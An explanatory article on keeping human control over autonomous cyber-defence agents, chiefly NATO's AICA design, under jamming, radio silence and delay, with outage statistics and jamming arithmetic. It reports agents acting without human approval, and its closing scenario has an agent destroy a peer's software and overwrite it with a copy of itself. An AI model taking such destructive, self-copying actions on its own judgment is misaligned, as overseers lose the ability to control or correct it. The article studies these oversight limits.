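# Human Oversight of Autonomous Agents When Communications Are Intermittent

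## What is the problem, and who stated it?

Human oversight of an autonomous agent means that people can watch a machine that chooses its own actions, give it orders and change how it behaves. This requires communication, but some of these machines work where communication is intermittent. A drone may fly into an area where an enemy jams the radio, a vehicle may stop transmitting to avoid being located, and a spacecraft may be so far away that a signal takes minutes to arrive. The machine still has to do something while it is out of contact, even if it only stops, so the people responsible for it must decide beforehand what it may do.

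Suppose an uncrewed supply vehicle is driving to a forward position. Before it left camp, a technician plugged in a maintenance computer carrying malware, which copied itself to the vehicle's steering computer. The malware is now searching the vehicle's internal network for the battle management system, which holds the vehicle's orders and its information about friendly and enemy forces. Defensive software on board detects the search. An analyst at headquarters could review the evidence and decide whether to shut down the infected computer, though that might leave the vehicle stopped in the open. But the enemy is jamming the radio, so the analyst receives nothing from the vehicle.

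Kott, Mancini and colleagues (2018) described defensive software of this kind for NATO in *Initial Reference Architecture of an Intelligent Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*. Their group's 2019 revision of the report contains a milder version of the case, in which the vehicle is still in camp and the radio works. A software defender runs on each main computer. The one on the steering computer detects the malware trying one network port after another, warns the other defenders and triggers a diagnostic notice to headquarters. The malware still gets into the battle management system and changes a configuration file, which triggers a second notice. Software at headquarters detects the rising rate of notices and queries the vehicle. When the malware targets the radio, the defender there is already blocking changes to the settings. The defenders then isolate their computers and start recovery,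 and a maintenance crew finds the malware and works out from the logs how it probably got in.

When the vehicle is on the road and its communications are jammed, notices, queries and the maintenance crew are all unavailable, and the software on board has to manage by itself. Kott and colleagues expected such cases, in which the agents would have to carry on a mission with damaged equipment or recover the vehicle "with minimal human intervention".

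### The basic terms

The defensive software in this example is an *agent*, which is software, alone or in a vehicle, that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to reach goals that people gave it. The *controller* is the person with authority to watch, command or change the agent. An analyst at headquarters is a remote controller; a soldier standing next to the vehicle would be a local one. Headquarters is the *control node*, the command post that the agent reports to and takes orders from. Military texts call it a C2 node, for command and control, and it may be staffed or automated. The *link* is the two-way connection between the agent and the control node. Communications are *intermittent* when the link goes up and down at times the controller cannot choose or fully predict.

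*Real-time control* means that a person sees a situation and changes the agent's action before that action, or its absence, does harm. Whether a controller has it comes down to a comparison of times:

report time + human decision time + order time < time until harm

Jamming lengthens the report time and the order time without limit. An untrained controller, or one with forty other alarms to handle, needs a long decision time however good the radio is. Fast malware shortens the time until harm, so even a skilled person with a perfect connection may be too late. These are three separate ways of losing control, though military writers on the subject often mention them together.

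People can control an agent in two ways. With a *human in the loop*, the agent acts only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts unless a person stops it. If the link drops and the designers have set no special behaviour for that event (a *fallback*), an agent with a human in the loop does nothing, and the malware carries on. In the same situation, an agent with a human on the loop goes ahead, and no remote controller can stop it.

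### Supervisory control

Engineers met a milder form of the problem in the early 1960s, when they began to consider how people on Earth could operate mechanical arms on the Moon despite the communication delay. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology timed a simple handling task with and without delay. They found that in some circumstances they could predict the completion time under delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell put a delay between the arm that the operator moves and the distant arm that copies it. Without instruction, most operators adopted a method that Ferrell called "move-and-wait", in which they made one movement without feedback and waited to see the result before making the next.

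Move-and-wait is accurate, but the operator must wait one full delay for each movement, so the time for a job grows roughly in proportion to the delay. In IEEE Spectrum (1967), Ferrell and Sheridan put the average loop delay to the Moon at 2.6 seconds, which they thought an operator might tolerate. For Mars they gave a minimum of 188 seconds, which they called excessive. That is about the one-way signal time when Mars is closest, and the full loop takes twice as long. A job of ten movements would therefore involve 26 seconds of waiting on the Moon and about an hour on Mars. To save time, each command must cover more of the job, which requires the distant machine to have some ability to sense, correct itself and choose.

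They saw two ways to give it that capacity. One was a robot that works independently, which people might occasionally reprogram but would mostly rely on to handle whatever happened. The other was *supervisory control*, which divides the work between a computer and a person. The computer, at the remote site, reads the sensors and makes the routine decisions. The person occasionally sets a sequence of subgoals, adjusts the machine's settings and makes up for its limited judgment. In their diagram, a fast control loop runs at the remote site from sensor to computer to motor and back, without waiting for signals from Earth. A slower loop connects the person to the remote machine. Another runs entirely on the operator's side, where a local computer simulates the remote machine so that the operator can try out a command and see a likely result before the real one arrives.

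An experiment from the same laboratory suggests how people behave as supervisors. S. G. McCandlish simulated a pair of jaws that lifted a block out of one hole and put it in another, under delayed and intermittent feedback. After many hours of practice, the operators could call on subroutines for parts of the job, such as centring the block over the hole. The display went off while a subroutine ran, but the operator could call it back up. The aim was to finish with as few commands as possible. At first the subroutines did not reduce the number of commands, because operators used them to make the work easier and did less well on the parts they still did by hand. The number fell only later. When a subroutine had bugs, the operators often called up the display to reassure themselves that the system was still working.

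In a later survey of research needs for space, Sheridan recalled that supervisory control had also proved useful with no delay in the channel, when avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object required the machine to react faster than a distant operator could. The NATO researchers would later make a similar argument about the speed of response to malware.

Supervisory control assumes that the link is slow but dependable, so the operator can always check on the machine, if a little late, and send the next subgoal. Ferrell and Sheridan noted in IEEE Spectrum that a machine that reliably handles complex subgoals may need to send back little, but that fixing a fault may take a good deal of communication. On a battlefield, faults and lost communications are likely to occur together, since the same enemy can cause both. An agent built for supervision is then pushed toward the other 1967 design,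 the robot that handles everything itself.

### The NATO group and its agent

NATO's Science and Technology Organization set up research task group IST-152, "Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense and Resilience", which began work in September 2016 and was chaired by Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) describes the group's task as producing a technical roadmap and a reference architecture, a common blueprint from which different member countries could buy or build compatible software. *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (Théron and Kott, 2019) reports that scientists from 11 countries developed the architecture over the three years to September 2019.

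The group held an open, unclassified workshop in Prague on 18–20 October 2017. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), an account of the workshop, lists the questions that participants thought most pressing, including how such an agent would work with people and how to make sure it would not take unwanted destructive actions. The first version of the architecture followed in March 2018 and the second in September 2019.

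The group called its design the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. It is meant for cases where malware has reached, or is suspected to have reached, one or more computers on a military vehicle. The agent is supposed to find the malware and then destroy or weaken it while staying hidden. Théron and Kott gave it five functions: to monitor the system it defends, detect signs of attack, devise countermeasures, carry them out, and report its actions to human operators. They called the architecture very preliminary and put everyday military use at least 10 to 15 years away.

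People would want a controller nearby because the agent can take destructive actions. To fight malware, it often has to delete or quarantine software on a friendly computer. In the March 2018 report, Kott and colleagues limited destructive actions to the computer where the agent resides and placed them under rules of engagement, the military rules on when force is allowed. They conceded that the agent might still "break" that computer, disable important software or destroy data. They argued that commanders must weigh this risk against the death or destruction the enemy could cause if the agent did not act.

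### The provision for human control

In its short statement on human control, the group requires designers to provide the means for a person to control the agent, but admits that those means will often be useless. Its members wrote several versions of the statement with slightly different wording, and the differences affect what follows from it.

| Text | Who controls | What the controller can do | How the text limits it |
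|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and colleagues, March 2018 | A remote or local human | "fully observe, direct, and modify the actions of the agent" | "human control is often impossible" |
| Kott, 2018 article | A remote or local human | Fully observe, direct and modify its actions | "human control will often be impossible" |
| Kott and colleagues, September 2019, assumptions | A remote controller, either a human or an automated control node | Observe, direct and modify its actions, and update its software | "such a remote control is often impossible" |
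| Kott and colleagues, September 2019, requirements | A remote or local human | Observe, direct and modify its actions | "when a need arises and circumstances permit" |

The article in the second row is Kott (2018), in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*. Its future tense fits its subject, ground warfare in roughly 2035 to 2050.

Observing means seeing what the agent is doing, directing means giving it orders, and modifying its actions means correcting what it does. The 2019 assumptions add updating the software, which changes the agent itself and therefore what it will do the next time nobody is overseeing it.

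The two 2018 texts say that *human* control is often impossible, right after mentioning that the controller may be local. Read literally, this includes control by a soldier beside the vehicle as well as by an analyst far away. The 2019 assumptions say more narrowly that *remote* control is often impossible, without mentioning a local controller in that sentence. They also allow the controller to be an automated control node, which widens the provision in another way, since the link may be working and orders arriving without any person at the other end.

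"Often impossible" is a prediction about how frequently control will fail, but none of these passages gives a figure for "often". "When circumstances permit" limits what a builder has to deliver. An agent that no controller ever managed to reach in the field could still meet the requirement, provided the means of control were there. Another item on the 2019 list lacks this condition and requires the agent to report data from which the external controller can judge its trustworthiness whenever the controller asks. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, a later introduction to the subject that is also for civilian readers, restated this requirement but applied it only when circumstances allow.

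### The argument, step by step

In the March 2018 report, the group concludes from its admission about human control that the agent can plan, analyse and carry out most or all of its actions autonomously. The reasoning runs over several paragraphs of the report, and the group's other papers help to fill it in. The steps, in order, are as follows.

1. **The enemy contests the link.** It jams the radio, or its listening forces the vehicle to keep radio silence. Communications with the rest of the force are then "limited and intermittent at best", and under some conditions there are none.
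2. **Central defence therefore often fails.** In the usual arrangement, sensors send data to a central site, where powerful tools and human analysts find the malware and correct the damage remotely. That arrangement needs the link in both directions.
3. **Nobody on the spot can take over.** Soldiers aboard are unlikely to have the skill or the time for cyber defence, and an uncrewed vehicle carries no soldiers.
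4. **Waiting is dangerous.** Malware that meets no resistance can do major damage, slip away from the defending agents or destroy them.
5. **So the agent must plan and act alone.** It has to do most or all of its work without support or guidance from a human expert.

The first three steps and the conclusion come from Kott and colleagues. The fourth step is clearest in the Prague workshop report, where Kott and colleagues called for agents that react "far faster than human reaction time", before malware can do these things. The 2018 architecture report makes the same point when it mentions the death or destruction that could follow if the agent does not act.

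"Alone" also means without other agents. The group wanted agents on different vehicles to cooperate, but expected that in most cases the enemy would either impair their communications or listen in on them. So an agent that has lost contact with its controller has usually lost contact with the agents on other vehicles too.

Jamming explains only the loss of remote control, because a soldier in the vehicle can still communicate with its computers through a cable or a screen. Step 3 rules out local control on the grounds of training, workload and the absence of a crew, none of which depends on reception. The group needs both steps to conclude that no human can control the agent, rather than only that headquarters cannot reach it. Whether the two steps together establish step 5 is a separate question. The Prague participants did allow for the agent to ask a person, if it has a way to reach one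 and enough time.

### The group's other reasons

Besides poor connectivity, Theron and colleagues gave two more reasons for autonomy: human cyber experts will always be scarce on the battlefield, and human reactions will be too slow. They ranked none of the three first. They argued that systems in battle can tolerate hardly any failures, so the response to an attack has to start at machine speed. In terms of the earlier comparison, the human decision time alone can exceed the time until harm.

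They also noted that isolation limits ordinary maintenance, because specialists can examine a vehicle's full cyber health only while it is connected at base, before or after a mission. An attack during the mission needs an immediate response when no specialist is available. They sorted military systems by how much harm a failure would do, as well as by whether the link works. Office networks and peacetime command systems would keep their human-staffed security centres. Combat command systems, communications, weapons and the systems that run a ship or a vehicle would need autonomous defence because their failure would do more harm.

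Kott's 2018 article has the longest list. It includes:

- the sheer number of friendly machines that an enemy could attack
- the complexity and variety of the network as a whole
- the fast tempo of a battle full of robots
- the difficulty of central defence when the enemy contests communications
- the small number of soldiers, spread over a wide area
- the mental load that their other duties already put on them

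Only one of the six depends on a bad link. Kott thought it reasonable to expect a million connected devices per square kilometre, including civilian ones, around a brigade fighting in a large city. At that density, the controller can't attend to every report at once, so even one that arrives instantly has to wait behind others.

A year later Théron and Kott opened with three reasons for autonomous cyber defence: the spread of autonomous weapons, the growing complexity of military networks, and malware that finds its own targets and plans its own attacks. They mentioned lost communications only later, as one of several circumstances that would leave human operators mentally overwhelmed.

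By 2023 the case had partly shifted to civilian systems, and the explanation for the broken link had changed too. Kott pointed out that cutting or faking a system's communications with its monitoring centre may be among the first things sophisticated malware does. A self-driving car in peacetime can therefore end up as isolated as a vehicle at the front, without any jammer. Faked communications are arguably worse than none, since the centre may keep receiving reassuring reports. Kott added that when someone takes over a car at high speed, there are perhaps seconds, or less, to respond, which is too little time to wait for a human team.

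In the same chapter, Kott gave the remote centre a larger role than the 2018 argument might suggest. Kott accepted that the agent may be less capable than a competent remote centre, and that someone outside will have to step in if malware overcomes the agent. Kott therefore wanted the agent and the centre to coexist, with a clear protocol for handing responsibility from the centre to the agent and back.

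There was also some doubt within the group. In the Prague report, Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar thought it debatable whether an autonomous agent would be worth the extra training, changes to procedures and certification for systems that work in unreliable surroundings and either need a stable channel to decide quickly or must decide correctly under all conditions. Three other contributors, Benoit LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier, saw autonomy as the way to make up for restricted communications, provided it still left local and remote operators with an adequate grasp of the situation.

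## How do jamming, radio silence and delay cut people off?

A controller's options depend on why contact is poor. The supply vehicle in the earlier example cannot receive orders because an enemy is jamming its radio. If it were keeping radio silence instead, it could receive orders but could not report. A rover on Mars can receive orders and report, but every message arrives minutes late.

### Jamming

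Jamming affects the receiver, not the transmitter. The jammer's signal reaches the receiver's antenna along with the wanted signal and, if it is strong enough, drowns out the message. To block the data a drone sends to its ground station, for example, a jammer has to target the receiver on the ground. Blocking traffic in both directions requires enough jamming power at both ends, according to GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an online textbook on electronic warfare.

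In free space, with nothing in the way, the strength of the jamming relative to the signal is:

J/S = (Pj Gj / Pt Gt) × (dt / dj)²

- J/S is the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the receiver.
- Pj and Pt are the power of the jammer and of the friendly transmitter.
- Gj and Gt are their antenna gains, meaning how much more power each antenna sends toward the receiver than one that radiated equally in all directions.
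- dj and dt are the distances from the jammer and from the transmitter to the receiver.

*Electronic Warfare*, a set of U.S. Air Force Academy course slides, derives the inverse of this ratio, signal over jamming. The signal and the jamming each weaken with the square of the distance they travel. The wavelength and the gain of the receiving antenna affect both equally, so these two factors cancel out of the ratio.

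Suppose an operator is 10 km from a vehicle and a jammer is 1 km from it, with equal power and equal antennas. Only the distances then matter, so at the vehicle the jamming is (10/1)² = 100 times stronger than the operator's signal. Engineers write this as 20 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. To match the jammer, the operator would have to transmit with 100 times the power or move to 1 km from the vehicle.

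Some receivers can tolerate jamming stronger than the signal. In one exercise from the academy's slides, a radio works until the signal falls below 6% of the jamming. Its transmitter is 80 km away, with 1 kilowatt of power and an antenna gain of 3. The jammer has 2 kilowatts and a gain of 20, and has to come within about 72 km of the receiver to break the link.

By the same arithmetic, short links are harder to jam. *Rangzen* (2016), a design for passing messages between phones during a communications blackout, estimated that a 20-watt jammer, about 80 times as powerful as a phone, would have to come within 180 metres to disrupt phones 20 metres apart. It is therefore much harder to jam a vehicle's link to a soldier beside it than its link to an analyst at headquarters.

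Near the ground, distance matters even more. In *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, Warrington (2022) used a formula that accounts for ground reflection, with received power falling with the fourth power of distance. With antennas of equal height, the jammer in the 10 km example would then be 10,000 times stronger. Warrington also worked through a case with two radios 3 km apart and a jammer 4 km from one of them, where the jamming at that radio was about 3 dB stronger than the signal. The signal would match the jamming if the other radio came within 2.5 km. With the jammer at 3 km, the other radio would have to come within 1.9 km. With the jammer at 5 km, the limit grew to 3.1 km, so the radios could communicate without moving.

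This helps explain why jamming makes contact intermittent. A vehicle half a kilometre outside Warrington's 2.5 km line, driving toward its control node at 36 km/h, would regain contact in 50 seconds even if the jammer stayed the same. Hills, buildings and reflections add chance variation. In *Model to Calculate the Effectiveness of an Airborne Jammer on Analog Communications*, Vingson and Muhammad (2005) included these effects in a statistical model and found that a single jammer could seldom be relied on to exceed the required power. They recommended using two or more, spaced well apart.

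Published field tests are mostly small. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) reports 20 trials of jamming a drone's control link, with a 95% success rate within 50 metres. The drone stayed connected in only one trial, when it flew over the jammer while the jammer was switched off, so that trial was really a control. The trials confirm that a nearby jammer can reliably break such a link, but they don't show the range at which jamming starts to fail.

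### What people can do about jamming, and what it costs

The main technical defence against jamming is *spread spectrum*, which sends a signal over a much wider band of frequencies than the message needs. In one version, the sender multiplies each bit of the message by a long, fast code that both ends share. The receiver applies the same code, which gathers the signal back into a narrow band and spreads the jamming over a wide one. The receiver can then filter out most of the jamming.

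The benefit in decibels, called processing gain, is 10 × log₁₀(N), where N is the number of code elements per bit. USAFA ECE's *EP for Communications*, a reading from the same academy's engineering course, works through a code with 1,000 elements per bit, which gives 30 dB. Against a jammer 20 dB stronger than the signal, that leaves a 10 dB margin, so the vehicle in the 10 km example could receive its operator's signal again. If the jammer were 100 metres from the vehicle, it would be 40 dB stronger than the signal, and the gain would be 10 dB too small.

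*Communications Electronic Protection*, a textbook chapter from Argos Press, explains that to resist jamming, a sender must either occupy many channels to keep its data rate or stay in one channel and send much less. With 1,000 code elements per bit, one channel that could carry a million bits a second would carry a thousand. That is enough for an order to stop, but not for the video or system logs a person might need to decide whether to give that order.

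In the other common version, *frequency hopping*, both radios jump between channels in a prearranged sequence. The US Army's SINCGARS radio hops 111 times a second, according to the Air Force Academy's slides. A jammer has to follow the hops or spread its power over many channels, but *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), a US Army manual on electromagnetic warfare, warns that some advanced opponents can jam hopping radios. Both versions need the two ends to stay synchronised. If they synchronise using a short signal at the start of each message, an enemy can block the whole message by jamming that signal, according to the Argos Press chapter. An accurate clock at each end avoids this weakness.

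Encryption does not help against jamming, because it hides a message's content without making the signal easier to receive, but it does protect against false orders. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists forged messages and attempted takeovers among the consequences of deceptive jamming of a drone's control link.

A directional antenna picks up more from the direction of the friendly transmitter and less from elsewhere. It has to stay pointed at the transmitter, which is difficult when both ends are moving, and it does little against a jammer in the same direction as the operator. Some antennas can instead turn their least sensitive direction toward the jammer. The Argos Press chapter notes that this is of limited use in a network whose members keep moving.

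Relays shorten the distance the signal travels. In the 10 km example, a relay of equal power 2 km from the vehicle would reduce the jammer's advantage from 100 times to 4. But relays usually work best on high ground, where the enemy can most easily detect and jam them, and an automatic relay can retransmit the jamming along with the message. Putting the relay on a drone gives it height and mobility, but it still needs protection. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists frequency hopping, power control and special antennas for this purpose. Raising the transmitter's power is quicker to arrange, though small drones have little battery to spare.

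These measures work better together. A large force can combine several, but a small agent with one antenna and a limited battery may have only spread spectrum and whatever relay is in range.

Operators can also find it hard to recognize jamming. The Army manual describes subtle jamming, in which the operator hears nothing unusual and may assume that the radio is faulty. An agent that receives no orders may likewise be unable to tell whether the enemy is jamming it, its radio has failed, or the control node has nothing to send. The manual tells operators to keep transmitting under jamming, because the enemy often pauses to check whether traffic has stopped. An agent that goes quiet whenever it loses contact would show the enemy that the jamming was working.

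### Radio silence

Even when the link works, using it is sometimes a bad idea, because every transmission helps an enemy locate the sender by *direction finding*. A receiver with a suitable antenna measures the direction a signal comes from, which gives a line on the map that passes through the transmitter. A second receiver elsewhere gives another line, and the point where the two cross is a rough location, which the Army manual calls a *cut*. Three or more lines give a more precise *fix*. One moving receiver can also collect these lines if the sender transmits several times.

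The lines rarely meet at a single point, because terrain and weather bend radio waves. The miss grows with distance, and a bearing that is off by 2 degrees misses by about 700 metres at 20 km. More bearings shrink the uncertain area. By the manual's rule of thumb, a network of ground receivers can locate transmitters as far into enemy territory as the network is wide, so receivers spread over 80 km can search about 80 km deep. Once a commander has a location, artillery can fire at it.

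In *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* (2025), US Army captain McGovern called direction finding in support of such attacks the most acute electronic threat to US armoured units on the ground. McGovern thought command posts were especially vulnerable because they often stay in one place and transmit steadily. In Ukraine, Russian forces have used direction finding to locate drone control stations and shell them. The controller may therefore have as much reason as the agent to maintain radio silence.

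Short of complete silence, military forces can reduce the risk of detection by using the lowest power that reaches the receiver, compressing messages into short bursts, aiming the antenna away from the enemy or transmitting only at irregular times. Spread spectrum with enough processing gain can also keep a signal below the background noise, where an enemy without the code has trouble finding it. Most of these methods limit how much an agent can report or how soon.

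Under full radio silence, the agent switches off its transmitter but can keep listening if its radio can receive without transmitting. McGovern mentions one system that can't, the Joint Battle Command-Platform, which the Army uses to track vehicles and exchange messages. Its transceivers transmit continuously whenever they are on, so the crew can silence one only by turning it off or shielding it, which also cuts off incoming messages. Any link that needs the receiver to acknowledge each message has a similar problem.

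| Cause | Orders to the agent | Reports to the controller | What the controller mainly loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming near the agent | Blocked | May still get through | Directing and modifying |
| Jamming near the control node | May still get through | Blocked | Observing |
| Agent keeps radio silence | Get through if the agent can listen without transmitting | Withheld | Observing |
| Control node keeps radio silence | Withheld | May still get through | Directing and modifying |
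| Long distance | Arrive late | Arrive late | Timely control of fast events |

The table assumes that the jammer reaches only one end of the link, but a strong or well-placed jammer can block both. Still, blocking only one direction is common enough that Warrington treats it as a separate state of jamming, the next best for the jammer after a complete block.

Losing communication in either direction disrupts both forms of human control. With a human in the loop, the agent has to send a request and receive approval. With a human on the loop, the controller needs the agent's reports to know when to step in and a way to order it to stop. A controller who receives reports but can't send orders may see a mistake coming and be unable to prevent it. If the agent is silent, the controller can order it to stop, but has to learn from another source that stopping is necessary and will get no confirmation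 that the order arrived.

One-way orders are still useful if people plan for them. In the Prague workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Benoit LeBlanc, Paul Losiewicz and Sylvain Hourlier proposed routines that an agent would start when it received an order that required no reply. If no order could arrive, the agent would use a default that the operator already knew. They tied the agent's freedom of action to the emission-control level, so that people would know in advance how much it would do by itself at each level.

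Large crewed forces have operated under radio silence. During a 1988 exercise in Germany, McGovern recounts, the US Army's 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles more than 150 km in 42 hours under radio listening silence. The division had rehearsed the move, and military police and staff teams oversaw it from known places on the route, directing vehicles at refuelling and maintenance stops. This suits a planned road march, where most decisions can wait for the next stop. McGovern thought strict silence suited defence and logistics better than an attack, in which commanders have to coordinate and change plans quickly.

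### Delay

Distance slows communication without necessarily blocking it. Whether a person can still control an event in real time depends on how quickly it does harm. Counting from the moment the event begins, the condition is:

detection time + report travel time + human decision time + order travel time < time until harm

This adds detection time to the earlier comparison, because timing starts before anyone or anything has noticed a problem. Any time spent waiting for a lost link to return also counts.

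In defending against malware, the human decision is often the longest part of the delay. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) includes an imaginary timeline in which the defending agent detects suspicious activity 0.2 seconds after starting up and sends a message to its control node 0.02 seconds later. By the 3-second mark it has had no answer and turns to other agents. The times only illustrate the order of events and don't measure how fast real malware works.

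Suppose, though, that malware could disable a vehicle's steering computer 5 seconds after it became active. If detection took 0.1 seconds and the messages took another 0.1 to travel both ways, an analyst would have 4.8 seconds to read the alert, understand it and answer. An analyst who needed a minute would be too late even on a perfect link. If the same malware instead took two hours to copy files off the vehicle, the analyst could lose contact for ten minutes and still have time to stop most of the copying. Kott and colleagues' argument from speed is therefore strong for attacks that take seconds but weak for those that take hours, even on the same computer.

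For a Mars rover, most of the delay is the signal's travel time. Even when Mars is closest and the person on Earth decides instantly, a report and its reply take more than six minutes. A rover driving at 4 centimetres a second would go 15 metres in that time. When Mars is farthest away, the round trip takes about 45 minutes and the rover would go more than 100 metres. Nobody on Earth can stop it from hitting a rock that first appears on its cameras 2 metres ahead.

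The same people don't have this difficulty when they choose which rock the rover should examine next. The rock will still be there tomorrow, so the time until harm is long and the condition is easily met. If the rover stops when it is unsure, many of its driving problems can wait for a human decision too. Stopping helps the supply vehicle less, because the malware keeps running while the vehicle waits.

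This kind of delay is also predictable. Engineers can calculate when a message to Mars will arrive and plan around the delay, but the operator of a jammed vehicle does not know whether contact will return in a second or an hour.

### Why average availability misleads

Link quality often appears as a single percentage, such as "available 70% of the time". That figure is not enough to tell whether an agent can reach a person when it needs one. Suppose the link is up a fraction p of the time and outages end at random, with mean length m. The chance that an agent needing help makes no contact within a wait w is:

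(1 − p) × exp(−w/m)

The first part is the chance that the link is down when the need arises, and the second is the chance that the outage then lasts longer than the agent can wait. "At random" means that an outage is just as likely to end in the next second whether it has lasted one minute or twenty.

For a link that is up 70% of the time, the formula gives these chances of no contact:

| Longest the agent can wait | Outages average 10 seconds | Outages average 10 minutes |
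|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 18.2% | 29.8% |
| 30 seconds | 1.5% | 28.5% |
| 10 minutes | Almost zero | 11.0% |

For the same advertised availability, an agent that can wait 30 seconds almost always reaches someone when outages are short, but gains almost nothing by waiting when they are long. Both columns are somewhat optimistic because they count only the first moment of contact. The person still has to decide, and the link may have dropped again by the time the answer is ready.

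Even with no enemy involved, satellite internet outages did not fit the assumption of random endings in one set of measurements. *Robust Live Streaming over LEO Satellite Constellations* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,755 outages over three months of 2023 on two terminals of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. About 87% lasted less than 2 seconds, but 2.7% lasted more than 5, and the longest lasted 31. If outages ended at random and 87% were over within 2 seconds, only about 0.6% should have lasted more than 5 seconds, and a 31-second outage should practically never have happened. The paper also reports that the video application could need another 2 seconds to recover from a 1-second break, so a log of the radio link understates how long the user was without service.

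Rare long outages matter out of proportion to their number, because an agent is more likely to need help during a long outage than during a short one. If a link has 99 one-second outages for every hour-long one, the mean outage lasts 37 seconds. With 70% availability, the formula then gives a 13% chance of no contact within 30 seconds. The actual chance is about 29%, because nearly all the downtime comes from the hour-long outages.

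Outages can last an hour. *Mapping the Storm* (2026) tracked Starlink terminals through severe weather. One terminal lost service completely for about an hour during a thunderstorm. Another had a nearly unusable connection from 11:29 to 13:19, though this was only partly visible in the hourly averages.

The terminal's location also matters. *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships* (2026) reports 364 outages in 131.7 hours on one ship and 44 in 83.5 hours on another. That is roughly 2.8 an hour against 0.5, so an average would not represent either ship. Most outages lasted about a second or less. On the first ship, 84 occurred because something blocked the terminal's view of the sky, mostly while the ship was in port beside a bridge at Dubrovnik. Several logged outages could also belong to one event. For example, the terminal at Dubrovnik recorded about 6 seconds of consecutive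 failures under three different labels.

Buildings cause similar trouble for vehicles on land. In the test drives of *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), the main interruptions came when the car turned at an intersection. Just before one turn, Starlink and OneWeb, another satellite network, were both responding in under a tenth of a second. During the turn, the OneWeb connection disappeared for more than 20 seconds, while Starlink cut in and out at intervals of about a second. Having two links helped, but less than it would have if they had failed independently, because the same turn disrupted both. If two links are each down 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, both should be down only 9% of the time.

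Even after the view clears, a terminal may need time to find a satellite again. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026) attributes 45% of a moving terminal's outage time to searching the sky and 23% to obstruction. For a stationary terminal with a blocked view, obstruction accounted for 56% of outage time.

All of these outages came from weather, buildings and the movement of satellites, which are unrelated to malware, but an enemy can also cause an outage deliberately. The formula assumes that the agent's need for help is unrelated to the state of the link, which is false if the enemy starts jamming at the moment of the attack. Suppose half of all attacks come with jamming that outlasts the agent's wait. If ordinary outages average 10 seconds and the agent can wait 30 seconds, the chance of no contact during an attack rises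 from 1.5% to about 51%.

Five minutes of jamming a week lowers a link's long-run availability by only 0.05 percentage points. An enemy has reason to keep jamming brief, because the other side can locate a jammer by its transmissions and destroy it. An enemy that can afford to jam continuously, as McGovern reports of Russian forces along the front in Ukraine, doesn't need to time its jamming carefully. Designers who expect either kind of opponent need to plan for an agent that is cut off from human contact for an entire attack, however good the link was in peacetime.

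## What does the agent do when it asks and no answer comes?

An agent that receives no messages often cannot tell why, so it can only send a question and wait. In their 2019 report, Kott and colleagues gave their agent a procedure for this situation.

### The procedure

Kott and colleagues describe an example procedure that starts with a suspicious application running in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area where software cannot affect the rest of the computer.

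1. The agent recognises that the case needs a decision from the control node.
2. It sends a question, such as whether to delete the application.
3. If an authenticated order comes back, meaning one that the agent can verify came from the control node, the agent checks whether it can carry the order out. It may lack the necessary permissions, for example.
4. It answers that it will comply, or that it cannot and why.
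5. If it can comply, it makes a plan. Before removing an application, it has to find out which other programs depend on it, whether any essential service would stop, and how to conceal the removal from the enemy.
6. It carries out the plan and reports success, or failure with the reason.
7. If no answer comes, the agent decides locally.

Only the last step, a single line, deals with silence. Kott and colleagues do not say how long the agent should wait or whether it should ask again. They also leave a gap between steps 3 and 7, because a reply that fails authentication is neither a valid order nor silence. The safest reading is that the agent should treat such a reply as silence.

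Elsewhere, the report describes how the agent chooses between plans, mainly by comparing their effectiveness, speed and risk. If the situation is urgent, such as when the vehicle is in combat, the agent takes one of the first plans it has generated instead of waiting for better ones. So if no answer comes during combat, the agent will probably have considered fewer options than it would have in camp, although a mistake in combat could do more harm.

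The agent may also need to ask halfway through an action. If an action turns out to have serious security effects and the agent cannot adjust it, the agent is supposed to contact other agents, the control node or a human operator to agree on a new plan. Getting no answer is more of a problem at this point than before the action starts, because the agent has already changed something and doing nothing may leave the computer in a worse state than either finishing the action or undoing it.

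Under radio silence, the agent cannot even ask, and has to go straight to step 7 unless someone aboard can answer.

### Twenty-eight seconds

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes a scenario in which an agent asks for help and gets none. Kott and colleagues included it as an appendix to their report, and the imaginary timeline mentioned earlier comes from it. An agent, Blue-17, defends one friendly device, which could be an Android phone. Blue-19 and Blue-23 are similar agents on neighbouring devices, and Red-35 is the enemy's malware.

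| Time since start | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Blue-17 begins monitoring network traffic and logs |
| 0.1 s | Red-35 gets into the device unnoticed |
| 0.2 s | Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and infers a probable break-in |
| 0.22 s | Blue-17 asks the control node for instructions |
| 3 s | No answer has come, so Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 5 s | Both peers receive the question |
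| 10 s | Blue-17 reaches its time-out and stops waiting |
| 12 s | Blue-17 isolates Red-35 |
| 23 s | A reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature |
| 28 s | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's software |
| 28.3 s | Blue-17 overwrites Blue-23 with a copy of itself |

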